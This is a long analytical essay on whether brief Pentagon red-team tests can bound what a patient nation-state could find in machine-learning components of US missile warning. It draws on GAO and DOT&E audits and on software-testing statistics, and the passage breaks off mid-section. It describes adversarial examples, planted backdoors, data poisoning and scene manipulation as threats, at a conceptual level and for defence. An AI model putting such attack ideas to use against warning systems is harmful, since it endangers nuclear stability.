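# Limits of government red teams against nation-state attacks on AI in missile warning

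## Missile warning, machine learning and what a red team does

A missile warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and people a state uses to detect a possible ballistic missile attack on it. In the United States it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the wider set of sensors, networks and procedures the country uses to warn and direct its nuclear forces. The Pentagon tests its military systems partly by having its own specialists, called a red team, attack them for a few days or weeks. A rival state seeking to deceive or disable a warning system could prepare in secret for years. Missile warning has begun to use machine learning, software that learns from examples and can fail in ways its developers never programmed. Specialists disagree about whether a short test of such software can show any limit to what a patient rival might find.

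### From a sensor reading to a warning

The first sign of a missile launch is usually heat from the rocket's exhaust, which shines brightly in the infrared. Six satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect it from geostationary orbit, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). Other SBIRS sensors fly in highly elliptical orbits, and the surviving satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that began in the 1970s, still send data, according to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article from the Space Force's public affairs staff. A ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) is taking over the processing of this data into a form operators can read.

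The Upgraded Early Warning Radars each cover between 240 and 360 degrees and can detect and track missiles fired from land or from submarines. According to New Space Economy, a trade site that paraphrases official fact sheets, the radars' data goes into the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system and reaches the national leadership through the Missile Warning Center and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command.

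US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, uses both kinds of sensor to judge how seriously to take a possible launch seen from space. This is officially called dual phenomenology, according to a Nautilus Institute analysis of one of the command's instructions, and it means that two sensors working on different physical principles should agree. Something that causes a false alarm in a heat sensor, such as sunlight glinting off cloud, should not cause one in a radar. If each kind of sensor wrongly reported an attack on one day in a thousand, and the causes were unrelated, both would be wrong on the same day about once in a million days.

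That calculation depends on the causes being separate, and two developments make it less reliable. First, China and Russia are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that US ground radars struggle to track, as the Mitchell Institute (2022) warned, so the second sensor may be unable to confirm what the first detects. Second, Sodders describes plans for FORGE to take in radar data alongside the satellite data and correlate the two. This would clearly help operators, but a single fault in the shared software could then affect both reports, even though the sensors remain physically separate.

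Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, written in the 1980s, described the task of missile warning as detecting threats, assessing them and passing the assessment to those who must decide on a response. That outline still holds. Today's systems are semi-automated, and human operators still interpret the incoming data, writes Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. The usual example of the operator's role is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computer report an American launch, judged it false and did not alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, retells the story to warn against relying on it too heavily, since having a person in the chain does not eliminate the risks of AI. Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the computer, and an operator whose several screens all draw on the same learned model might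 have fewer reasons to doubt what they show.

### Where machine learning comes in

Warning AI means any machine-learning component that helps detect, classify or assess possible missile launches. The clearest public claim that the United States already uses warning AI comes from a contractor. On 23 September 2025 the Space Force accepted a new FORGE delivery for the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. SciTec (2025), which built the data-processing part, said that the delivery included "AI/ML throughout the stack" and made the system markedly more sensitive. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, confirmed the acceptance and credited the delivery with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection, but its announcement did not mention AI.

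I would not read much into that difference, because press offices leave things out. A company has good reason to advertise AI but little reason to invent it in a product its customer knows well, so SciTec's claim is probably true in some sense. But "AI/ML" could mean a filter that cleans up noisy images or a model that decides whether a bright spot is a missile, and neither announcement specifies which. An attacker would value the model far more. The delivery also had a narrow reach. Space Systems Command says it was for the 11th Space Warning Squadron and a dedicated workstation at the 26th Intel Squadron. Sodders says FORGE will support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron by early 2027, and she describes that squadron's round-the-clock watch as a mission that cannot fail.

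Other projects are further from use. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, Agahi reports. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, closed a call for proposals for a more ambitious tool, which nobody has fielded yet. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would merge radar, video, satellite imagery and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Its alerts would go to human analysts or straight into automated workflows. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses the request alongside the strain on missile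 defence crews in Ukraine and Iran.

Observers differ on how fast nuclear warning is adopting AI. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, with some progress in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) gives a more alarming account based on contracts and officials' statements, though much of it concerns tools for predicting and preventing launches. Both accounts can be right, because money and attention can go mainly to other military uses while learned components still enter warning systems through routine software upgrades, as SciTec's seem to have done.

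The US Congress has addressed this subject mostly indirectly. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the yearly defence policy act, calls AI an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks, but cautions that AI must not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. It also makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section places no comparable condition on the assessment the president receives before making that decision.

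The following year's act went further on testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a duty to write a security policy for all of the department's AI, a common framework for assessing AI models, and a bar on eliminating certain red teams without first giving Congress a certification. These provisions apply across the department, with no special regime for missile warning. The Senate had also wanted to speed up an AI platform for early warning among missile defence systems, but the final act left that out, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*

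The acceptance of FORGE and the text of the laws are confirmed. The contractor is the only source for the claim that FORGE uses machine learning, and the fusion tool is still a plan. The published announcements don't show how much any learned component affects an actual warning.

### Two failures a rival might want

A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. Technical faults have caused several, as Agahi notes, and a rival might want to cause one on purpose, perhaps to make commanders distrust their own system. That would be reckless, given how the other side might respond. A missed attack is the opposite failure, in which the system does not report a real attack, or reports it too late or with too little confidence for anyone to act. A state planning a first strike would benefit from causing this failure.

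Reducing the risk of false alarms tends to increase the risk of missing an attack, and vice versa. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes a false alarm harder to produce. But if people actually refused to act on one kind alone, the failure of either sensor would be enough for an attack to be missed. Software that discards false tracks has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it might discard a true one. A red team that tests only for false alarms therefore leaves the risk of missed attacks untested.

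### The vocabulary of testing

A red team attacks its own side's system, with permission, to find weaknesses. For US weapons, military test organisations carry out the cybersecurity assessments and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes this arrangement and reports that testers with fairly simple tools could take control of weapon systems.

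GAO defines an attack surface as the sum of the points "where an attacker can try to enter or extract data from an environment". In its example of a house, each smart thermostat, oven or speaker connected to the internet adds a way in. For Warning AI, the definition has to be broadened to include points where an attacker can influence the system without entering it. An infrared satellite takes in whatever appears in front of it, so the scene it watches is also part of the attack surface.

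Any claim about security needs a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can reach and can spend. For example, a claim that a safe will hold for thirty minutes against a burglar with hand tools does not cover a burglar with explosives. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers, which GAO lists as nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. A nascent attacker has little organised capability and only public information about the target. An advanced attacker may run long, complex operations that draw on several intelligence sources, and may build detailed technical knowledge of the system before doing any damage. A rival nuclear power belongs in the advanced tier.

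An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong answer. For example, changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model or component and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A face-recognition lock with a backdoor might work correctly for years but open for any stranger wearing one particular pair of glasses. Data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, is one way to plant a backdoor and one of the risks the new security policy has to cover.

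Testers may have white-box access, which means full knowledge of a model's internals, or black-box access, which means seeing only its inputs and outputs. The Defense Innovation Unit's call for proposals requires vendors to document their algorithms, models and training data for government evaluation, which would bring testers closer to white-box access. A rival would usually start with less than black-box access, unless it stole the model.

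Dwell time is how long an attacker or red team can stay inside a system and explore it. An adaptive attack targets the particular defence under test, as when a spammer rewords a message after learning what the filter blocks. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The rediscovery rate is the share of the flaws known to one party that another party finds independently in a given period. If testers know of 100 flaws and a rival finds 10 of them within a year, the rate is 10% a year.

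### Three meanings of "bound"

A bound is a justified limit on what an attacker can do. People use the word in three different ways, and much of the disagreement about red teams comes from switching between these meanings.

The most demanding result is a complete list of every attack that works. Testing can produce one when there are few possibilities. A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a tester can try them all. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has more than 10^24,000 possible versions, which is far too many to test. A test can show that a list is incomplete by finding an attack that isn't on it, but for a system of this size only a mathematical proof could show that the list is complete, and only within the proof's assumptions.

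A ceiling on probability is more modest: an attack of a stated kind succeeds at most so often. Here testing does give real support. If testers make *n* independent attempts of one kind and all of them fail, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If 300 red-team attempts of one kind all fail, the ceiling on their success rate is about 1%. That figure applies only to further attempts drawn from the same pool in the same way. A rival searches for attacks, keeps the ones that work and discards the rest, rather than drawing one at random.

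Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. A red team that makes 300 attempts has about a 97% chance of finding nothing, and its ceiling of 1% will be perfectly correct. A rival that can make 30,000 attempts on a copy of the system has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The team's number was sound, and it answered a question that the rival had no need to ask. (The example assumes that the rival has a faithful copy and can tell when it has succeeded, neither of which it would get for free.)

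The third meaning is that no attacker of a given kind can succeed with less than a certain amount of money, skill or time. A red team's success shows the most an attack would need, not the least. If five people break in within three days, an attack needs at most fifteen person-days. If the same five people fail for two weeks, we know only that two weeks were not enough for them. A team with a better idea might need an afternoon. Concluding that any attacker would need at least a given amount takes further evidence, for instance that many capable teams, working separately and with good access, all failed at a similar level of effort.

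All three also hold only as of a specific date, as GAO notes of assessment findings. FORGE's managers intend to keep developing it indefinitely so that they can add new sensors and software. A bound on one version applies to a later version only if someone can show that the changes do not affect it.

### The question and three answers to it

The defender has a limited time to test both kinds of failure, the whole attack surface and every version of the software. The rival may search for years, and it needs only one method that works on the day it chooses. GAO describes attackers who gain full access to a system and then wait for an opportune moment. Can the defender's short test justify a bound on what the rival will have found by the time it attacks, and if so, in which of the three senses?

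Views differ on whether a red team's failure to break a system can show that a state would fail too. One view is that it cannot, because a brief search by one team misses too much of what a state could find with more time, more people and better intelligence. A second is that today's tests cannot, but better ones could if red teams had longer dwell time, fuller access and a method for quantifying their failures. A third is that the comparison overestimates the rival state, which must work without access to the real system, cannot rehearse openly, and has to trust its method on the one occasion when being wrong could mean nuclear war.

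## The case that short tests cannot bound a state's options

Much of the evidence for the first view comes from the people who run the Pentagon's tests and the auditors who read the results. They regularly ask for more testing, but for years they have written in public reports that a test lasting days or weeks finds only some of the flaws a well-funded state could find.

### What the auditors found

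For its 2018 review, GAO read reports of cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapon systems under development. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in that period had flaws serious enough to put its mission at risk, and testers often needed very little time to exploit them. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system.

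Defenders often failed to notice the test teams. One team operated inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it made no effort to hide. One system's intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. On another system, the testers forced a restart and nobody suspected an attack, because the system often crashed for no clear reason. Failures like these give a real attacker time. The intruders behind the 2014 theft of US government personnel files, an example GAO uses, stayed in the networks for at least 14 months.

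Programme offices were also slow to fix known flaws. The managers of one system had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and returning testers used the old flaws to take control again. The managers said they had worked out a solution but had not implemented it because of a contractor's error. A team testing a different system exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

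GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knows about only a small part of the flaws that exist. This is an inference from how the tests work, because nobody can count unknown flaws.

### Why an early success leaves so much unexplored

Most of the assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks. Outside events cut one short, leaving the team 41 hours. Pentagon officials told GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years on the same target. One analyst working ordinary hours for three years would have about 6,000 hours, roughly 150 times what that team had, and a state can employ more than one.

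With so little time, testers look for the easiest way in. Once they find it, they have good reason to stop looking for others and explore what an attacker could do from there. The owner then learns a lot about how far an intruder could get, but almost nothing about the other ways in.

Suppose a system has 20 possible entry points, and a team has ten days to test it and needs a day to examine each one. If the team gets in through the first entry point on the first day and spends the other nine days exploring the inside, it learns nothing about the other 19. If it had spent all ten days failing to get in, the owner would at least know that ten entry points had each withstood a day's work. Teams therefore tend to examine the attack surface least thoroughly in the worst-defended systems.

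Unrepaired flaws make short tests even less informative. If a second team can get in through a flaw the first team reported, it does not need to search for a new one, so the owner learns little beyond what the first test showed.

A simple model gives a sense of how much the difference in time could matter. Suppose that a certain kind of flaw takes a skilled team 500 days to find on average, and that the team is equally likely to find it on any day it is still looking. The chance of finding a particular flaw within *t* days is then

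1 − e^(−*t*/500).

That is about 2% for a ten-day test and about 89% for three years of searching. If a system has ten such flaws, a ten-day test will find none of them about 82% of the time, while a rival of equal skill can expect to find about nine of them in three years. So a clean test result is quite compatible with a rival having plenty of options. (I chose 500 days for illustration. The model also gives the rival the same access as the testers, which a real rival would have to obtain somehow.)

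One Pentagon test official made a similar point to GAO without mathematics. The official thought the time testers take to break a password is a poor measure of security, because an adversary with months or years available would hardly care whether it took a few hours or a few days. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks that would take too long to be useful, such as fifty years.

### What testers may not touch

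Some limits would remain even if tests were much longer. The tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. One system used its contractor's corporate networks, which the test team had no permission to attack. Another team could not use classified networks to reach its target because of security concerns, and in several tests the connections to outside systems were restricted or simulated. Testers generally did not test special components such as industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery.

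A rival doesn't have to respect any of these restrictions, and some attackers have clearly gone where testers could not. *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal year 2019, describes an analysis of past breaches at contractors working on several major programmes. The stolen information was extensive enough to help adversaries degrade important military systems. Contractors also build much of Warning AI, as SciTec did for FORGE. A contractor's network may hold a model's code, its training data and records of its weaknesses, and a rival with access might also be able to plant something before the government takes delivery.

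Radio is another easily overlooked part of the attack surface. GAO pointed out that radar and radio receivers are possible ways into a system, though programme officials often felt safe because their systems had no direct internet connection. Major exercises and a small number of tests later showed that relatively simple radio attacks could seriously disrupt missions, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal year 2022. These findings concern military systems in general, and DOT&E does not mention warning radars among the targets, but a warning radar has to receive outside signals to work.

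The argument for the first view can now be put in four steps:

1. A short test covers only the parts of the attack surface that the rules allow and that the team has time to reach.
2. Within those parts, testers take the easiest route, so the flaws they report are mostly the easy ones.
3. A flaw that takes too long to find in two weeks may be well within reach of a team that has years.
4. When the test ends, therefore, nobody knows how many usable flaws remain or how much effort the cheapest of them would take.

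If this is right, a short test cannot provide a complete list of attacks, since the testers never tried to make one. It can put an upper limit on the probability of success only for attempts like the testers' own. It also cannot establish the minimum effort an attack requires. The two people who took control of a system in a day showed only that this minimum was at most two person-days, and that limit may no longer hold once the owner repairs the flaws they used.

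### How far the audit supports the argument

GAO deliberately chose nine programme offices to interview so as to cover a variety of weapons, and it warns that they do not represent all programmes. It also selected which test reports to read. The most striking cases therefore do not show that a typical weapon system can be compromised in a day. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people with physical access to the equipment. The broader finding that tests consistently turned up mission-critical flaws has more support, because it also appears in DOT&E's annual report for 2017.

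A more serious objection is that the flaws were basic. Testers got in through problems like badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications, which an owner can fix. The next team would then need longer, perhaps much longer. The tests of 2012 to 2017 show that neglected systems are easy to break, but not that a patient state would still find flaws in a well-maintained one. The systems were also still in development, so their owners could repair them before anyone relied on them.

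The objection is fair, but it depends on owners making the repairs. Correcting 1 flaw in 20 is a poor record, and even willing owners can be slow. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software corrections within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a correction on such a complex system could take months. During those months a rival may also know about the flaw, because publishing a correction reveals what was wrong.

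Secrecy also slows repairs. The Pentagon classifies flaws in fielded systems so highly that officials who assessed weapons across the department could not tell staff on one programme about specific flaws they had found in another. Staff on one heavily connected weapon said that it was only as secure as its weakest link, and that they knew nothing about the flaws in the systems it connected to. There are good reasons to keep these flaws secret, but a rival that steals information from several programmes might see connections that the programmes' own staff cannot.

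None of the audit's findings concerned a learned model. Warning AI runs on ordinary computers and networks, so the findings do apply to those systems, where an intruder might alter the model's inputs or suppress its outputs. The audit provides no evidence on whether someone could deceive the model itself by changing what a satellite detects.

### Red teams below the level of a state

A rival state may also be more capable than the testers. DOT&E relies on red teams certified by the US National Security Agency, and in 2019 it listed eight of them. It reported that most could imitate moderately capable attackers at best, and that none could "routinely operate at the advanced nation-state level". DOT&E monitored more than 60 cybersecurity tests across 36 programmes that year, and in most of them the simulated attacker was significantly weaker than an advanced adversary would be.

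The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers. GAO describes limited attackers as using publicly available tools against networks that are easy to reach, and moderate attackers as able to write custom software and get into more isolated networks. Advanced attackers have better intelligence about the target, so they can try things that a moderate team could not do even with extra time, such as using a stolen design document to find a weak point not visible from outside. If a system withstands a moderate team, its owner learns something useful about moderate attackers but not much about advanced ones.

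The word "routinely" allows for exceptions. DOT&E also funds a group of specialists from national laboratories, universities, industry and the red teams, which has worked on nuclear command systems. This group may sometimes come closer to what a state can do. But there are few such specialists, and DOT&E has had trouble keeping even its ordinary teams at full strength. By 2019 several teams had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively and their certification was in doubt.

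Three years later the gap was still large. DOT&E reported that red teams had too little time on the networks, too few tools and weaker techniques than real attackers. Their exercises had unrealistic rules, and nobody planned their attacks as a single campaign from start to finish. Commanders seldom allowed disruption that would really test their staff, because training came first. As a result, DOT&E had only limited data on whether US forces could carry out their missions under attack by an advanced adversary.

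The best intelligence about what rivals can do is so highly classified that assessment teams cannot make full use of it. A red team may therefore have to imitate an attacker whose methods it is not allowed to know.

Staffing then got worse as many experienced operators left for private companies that offered higher pay and remote work. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal year 2023 says that the red teams had lost many of their mid-level and most senior operators over several years, and that replacing them would take many years and much more money.

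Red teams sometimes fail. In fiscal year 2022, at least two of the major military commands had strengthened their headquarters networks so much that red teams could not break in, or could not move around when the organisers gave them initial access. The following year, DOT&E saw more cases in which defenders stopped a red team before it reached its objectives.

Short tests are probably best read as evidence about weaker attackers. DOT&E itself drew that conclusion, writing that network defences had improved against low-level and mid-level threats. It was much less confident about stronger ones, warning in 2023 that a persistent adversary is "highly likely to penetrate any defensive perimeter, given enough time". It added that red teams which did get past the perimeter generally succeeded. The warning is a judgement based on experience rather than a measurement, since DOT&E did not quantify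 the likelihood or say how much time would be enough.

The Pentagon has started to design its networks on the same assumption. Under an approach called Zero Trust, defenders assume that an intruder is already inside and strictly control who can reach each piece of data. DOT&E says that years of its own assessments support this assumption. In effect, the department no longer tries to show that its perimeters will hold and is trying to limit the damage when they fail.

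Zero Trust would help Warning AI, for example by making it harder for an intruder to change a model or read its code, but it would do nothing about a rival who changes the scene in front of the satellite.

### What longer tests find

DOT&E's main answer to the shortage of time is a programme called persistent cyber operations, which gives red teams much longer on military networks. An ordinary exercise or test lasts one to two weeks, but one persistent operation in fiscal year 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams in several parts of the world. DOT&E reports that the planners chose specific targets based on real intelligence. The teams could explore slowly and quietly, then pass any access they gained to the red teams in scheduled exercises.

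As early as 2019, DOT&E reported that the longer operations had uncovered a number of previously undetected critical vulnerabilities, and that repairs had followed. This is the best public evidence that short tests miss serious flaws. GAO had inferred from the limits of the tests that such flaws must exist, but the testers found some by staying longer.

DOT&E's public reports don't say when the teams found the flaws. If most of the discoveries came in the first two months and then slowed, the teams might have been running out of flaws to find. But if they were still finding them at the same rate in the sixth month, a seventh would probably have produced more. The reports also don't separate the effect of the extra time from that of the better planning and intelligence that came with it.

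In the simple model above, extending a test from ten days to 180 raises the chance of finding a particular 500-day flaw from 2% to about 30%. That would let the owner repair about three of the ten flaws, but the rival in the example would still expect to find about six of the remaining seven.

Coverage was also limited. In 2023 the persistent teams supported seven commands, and DOT&E hoped eventually to offer every command an operation each year. Strategic Command had taken part in fiscal years 2019 and 2022, though it is unclear from the public reports whether these operations involved missile warning. The Missile Defense Agency's persistent operation in 2022 covered the networks it uses to develop the missile defence system, which DOT&E notes are not the operational networks.

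### Testing a system that has to stay on

Nuclear command systems are also hard to test because they are always in use. In 2022 and 2023, DOT&E reported that NC3 lacked the spare capacity to support operations and testing at the same time. An owner can take a new aircraft out of service for a fortnight while a red team tries to break it, but taking a warning system out of service, or letting a red team interfere with it while crews are watching for missiles, could cause the missed attack or false alarm that the test is meant to prevent.

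The age of the equipment makes testing harder too. NC3 mixes old and new systems, and the Pentagon is replacing parts of it while the rest keeps running. A red team might finish testing one configuration just as engineers are installing the next.

Even so, DOT&E took part in classified assessments of NC3's cybersecurity during fiscal year 2019, at the request of Strategic Command and two other Pentagon offices. The most senior defence officials heard the results, and DOT&E says they then paid much more attention to the subject. In 2022 its staff met 20 organisations responsible for parts of NC3 to discuss how they were strengthening their systems, and DOT&E credits the work with many important improvements. The findings are secret, so the public can judge the conditions under which testers work on NC3 but not how well the systems did, which could be better or worse than those conditions suggest.

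A partial solution is for red teams to attack a copy of the system. In 2023 DOT&E was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older NC3 systems, on which red teams could try things that would be too difficult or disruptive on the live networks. They could also work on the copy without the time limit of a short test.

The copy's value depends on how faithful it is. If a red team breaks the copy, engineers can check whether the original has the same flaw. If the team fails, the original may be strong, or the copy may lack the component, setting or connection that an attacker would use. DOT&E said the environment still needed validation, meaning a check that it behaves like the real system. This problem is common in weapons testing. In fiscal year 2025, the office rejected one test plan and one programme's master plan because there were not enough resources to validate the simulations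 they relied on, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

The copy covers only some of the older systems. Learned components are more likely to come with new software, as they seem to have in FORGE, so the copy may not include the part of missile warning that is hardest to test.

### The position in 2026

In March 2026, DOT&E was still reporting some of the same obstacles that GAO had described more than seven years earlier. The limitations it found in that year's testing included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. It also recommended assessing the facilities where contractors write military software and the relevant supply chains.

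DOT&E judged 6 of the 12 systems it assessed in fiscal year 2025 to be survivable, meaning able to withstand attack, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. This improvement may be due to chance. Even if the underlying rate had stayed at 30%, a batch of 12 would do at least this well about one time in eight. Survivability covers physical attack as well as cyberattack, but the systems that fell short did so mainly because of cyber weaknesses.

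Testing of AI had started later. In 2022 DOT&E formed a working group to find good ways to test it. The next year DOT&E held the first of a series of tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, and arranged to receive models still in development so that red teams could practise attacking them. This work was preparatory, and DOT&E's accounts of both years contain no results from attacks on a learned model in service. By 2026 DOT&E had completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack, but it still listed software integration and data analysis among the skills testers needed to measure the risks of AI.

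By then the department had also cut its testing workforce. DOT&E said it planned to study the remaining staff to find gaps in expertise. In the same report, it called for more trained testers and red-team members to meet growing demand, and said the cyber teams had to be fully staffed and trained in the latest methods of attack. Until that study is complete, it will be hard to tell whether the Pentagon's red teams have moved closer to or further from a rival state's level since 2019.

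## The case that better red teams could give a usable bound

Many of the weaknesses in today's tests come from decisions about money, rules and schedules that the Pentagon could change. It owns the systems, so it can give a red team the blueprints, leave it in place for months and require it to keep records that support a statistical estimate. On this view, the short tests of the past bound the risk very little because nobody designed them to do so. A test designed for that purpose might quantify the remaining risk, at least for a specified kind of attacker.

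### Giving testers what a rival must steal

Some programme officials interviewed for GAO's 2018 review thought the tests were unfair. Officials on one programme objected that the testers had more information and access than an adversary would. On another, testers had asked for design details, and officials thought a test was unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to point out the problem areas. The test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed these complaints, replying that adversaries do not work to a tester's deadline or budget and that the extra access lets a test imitate a moderate or advanced attacker more closely.

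The testers had the stronger argument, at least when the attacker is a state. An outsider with years to work may well steal the design documents it lacks at the start, and intruders have already taken similar material from defence contractors. Testers who receive the documents on the first day don't have to spend part of a short test stealing them, and can use that time to find out what a thief could do with them.

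Full access to Warning AI would give testers at least four things. Design documents would show which component feeds which, so testers wouldn't have to map the system themselves. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would let them calculate how a change in the input would shift its answer. The training data would show which kinds of launch the model had few examples of. A sensor simulator, which generates what a satellite or radar would report, would let them try thousands of scenes without touching the live system.

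In the simple model from the previous section, a ten-day test had a 2% chance of finding a flaw that takes a skilled team an average of 500 days to find. If full access made the team ten times faster, that chance would rise to 18%. In a six-month operation, the same access would raise the chance from 30% to 97%, which is higher than the 89% chance for a rival searching for three years without it.

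(The factor of ten is only for illustration. A programme could measure the real one by giving two equally skilled teams the same system, one with the documents and one without. And a rival that steals the documents gets the same speed-up.)

Access also makes a red team's failure to break in stronger evidence that the system is secure. A team that has to guess at the design may find nothing because it guessed wrong. A team with the weights, the data and the simulator is less likely to fail for that reason. It could still fail because no one on the team thought of the right attack, and more documentation wouldn't fix that.

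Someone has to arrange this access in advance, usually in a contract. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2023 that the Pentagon was moving secret data and critical missions to commercial cloud services but could not test those services independently, because the companies limited access to their infrastructure. Both the cloud contracts and recent legislation required such tests. Testers could face similar limits on a warning model that a contractor regards as its property.

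### Estimating what the test missed

A team can't judge from its access alone when it has searched enough. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose automated testing tool was used to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough, or how much risk could remain when testing stopped. The company said the decision to stop was based mostly on experience.

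*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) takes its alternative from ecology, treating each software test as an insect and each distinct behaviour it reveals as a species. A biologist who samples insects in a rain forest will never catch every species, but can infer something about the missing ones from how often each caught species has turned up. If nearly all of them have turned up many times, few common species can remain uncaught, but if many have turned up only once, the next trap will probably hold a new one.

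The main formula is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. After *n* tests, the chance that the next one reveals something new is about

*f*₁ / *n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of findings that the testers have seen exactly once. Suppose a red team runs 2,000 tests and has 6 such findings. The estimate is 6/2,000, or 0.3%, so the team can expect to wait about 330 tests for its next discovery.

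Any one of the 2,000 tests, had it been run last, would have revealed something new only if none of the other 1,999 had shown the same thing. That is true of exactly 6 tests. If the next test resembles those already run, its chance of revealing something new should therefore be about 6 in 2,000.

Böhme also uses the number of findings seen exactly twice, *f*₂, to estimate how many remain undiscovered, as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If our team has three such findings, the estimate is 36/6, or 6 still to find. A further formula predicts that another 2,000 tests would reveal about four of the six. The team can then run those tests to check the prediction, which is a more direct check than most claims about undiscovered flaws allow.

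The method also works when a team has found no flaws, because it can count harmless behaviours. Böhme ran an automated tool for a week on a widely used program for reading images, and it found no crashes. The species here were paths, the different routes an input can take through the program's code. After 12 hours the tool had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. An undiscovered crash has to lie on an undiscovered path, so these figures are also upper bounds on the chance that the next input causes a detectable crash.

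The tool was trying well over a thousand inputs a second, so even with a chance of 0.8 in a million per input, it could expect to find a new path about every 15 minutes. The formula gives the risk per attempt, which falls as discoveries accumulate. To know the danger over a year, an owner also has to estimate how many attempts a rival could make in that time.

Such estimates are also limited in how far ahead they can forecast. Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against extrapolating beyond about twice the size of the sample, although some of his own forecasts held up at ten times. For a ten-day test, twice the sample is twenty days, while three years is about 110 times the length of the test.

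More recently, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) used a refined Good–Turing estimate to extrapolate further, to a hundred times its sample. It did so for a different purpose, to gauge how much a language model knows but has not yet expressed. Unlike the theorems a model knows, however, an attacker might change behaviour to avoid being counted.

### Searches that learn

The basic estimate assumes that each test comes from the same pool in the same way, but good testers and modern automated tools follow up on whatever looks promising.

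One forecast in Böhme's own experiment was far too low. Ten minutes into a run, the tool had exercised 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the tool's adaptive search, and the forecasting method could not have predicted it. Most of his other forecasts were within about a percentage point.

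Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that this was a general problem. When a tool learns as it goes, the ordinary estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing when reaching an acceptable level of risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposed new estimators that account for the learning.

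Estimates can also come out too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that discoveries often arrive in clusters, since a program that enters an unfamiliar region may show a thousand new behaviours at once. In their example, the hundredth test raises the number of behaviours seen once from 4 to 1,021. The older method divides that number by the 100 tests and gives an estimate of about 10, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Their method instead counts the tests that contain at least one such behaviour. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth of the older method's.

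A red team faces the same choice about what to count. If one weakness in a warning model lets testers fool it in 50 slightly different scenes, a report could list one finding or 50, and the choice would change the estimate of what remains. For missile warning, underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating because it can lead an owner to stop looking too soon, while overestimating mostly wastes the testers' time.

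A statistical guarantee covers only the flaws that testers can recognise, as Böhme warns, because a test may trigger a security failure without anyone noticing. No estimator removes this limit. When testing a warning model, a simulator that records whether it has simulated a launch can flag wrong answers automatically. Testers would find it harder to recognise a failure in which the model's report is correct but its confidence is slightly too low for anyone to act on.

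### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

Good–Turing estimates the chance of a new kind of finding. A second approach is to take a particular failure that has not happened yet and measure how close the test came to it.

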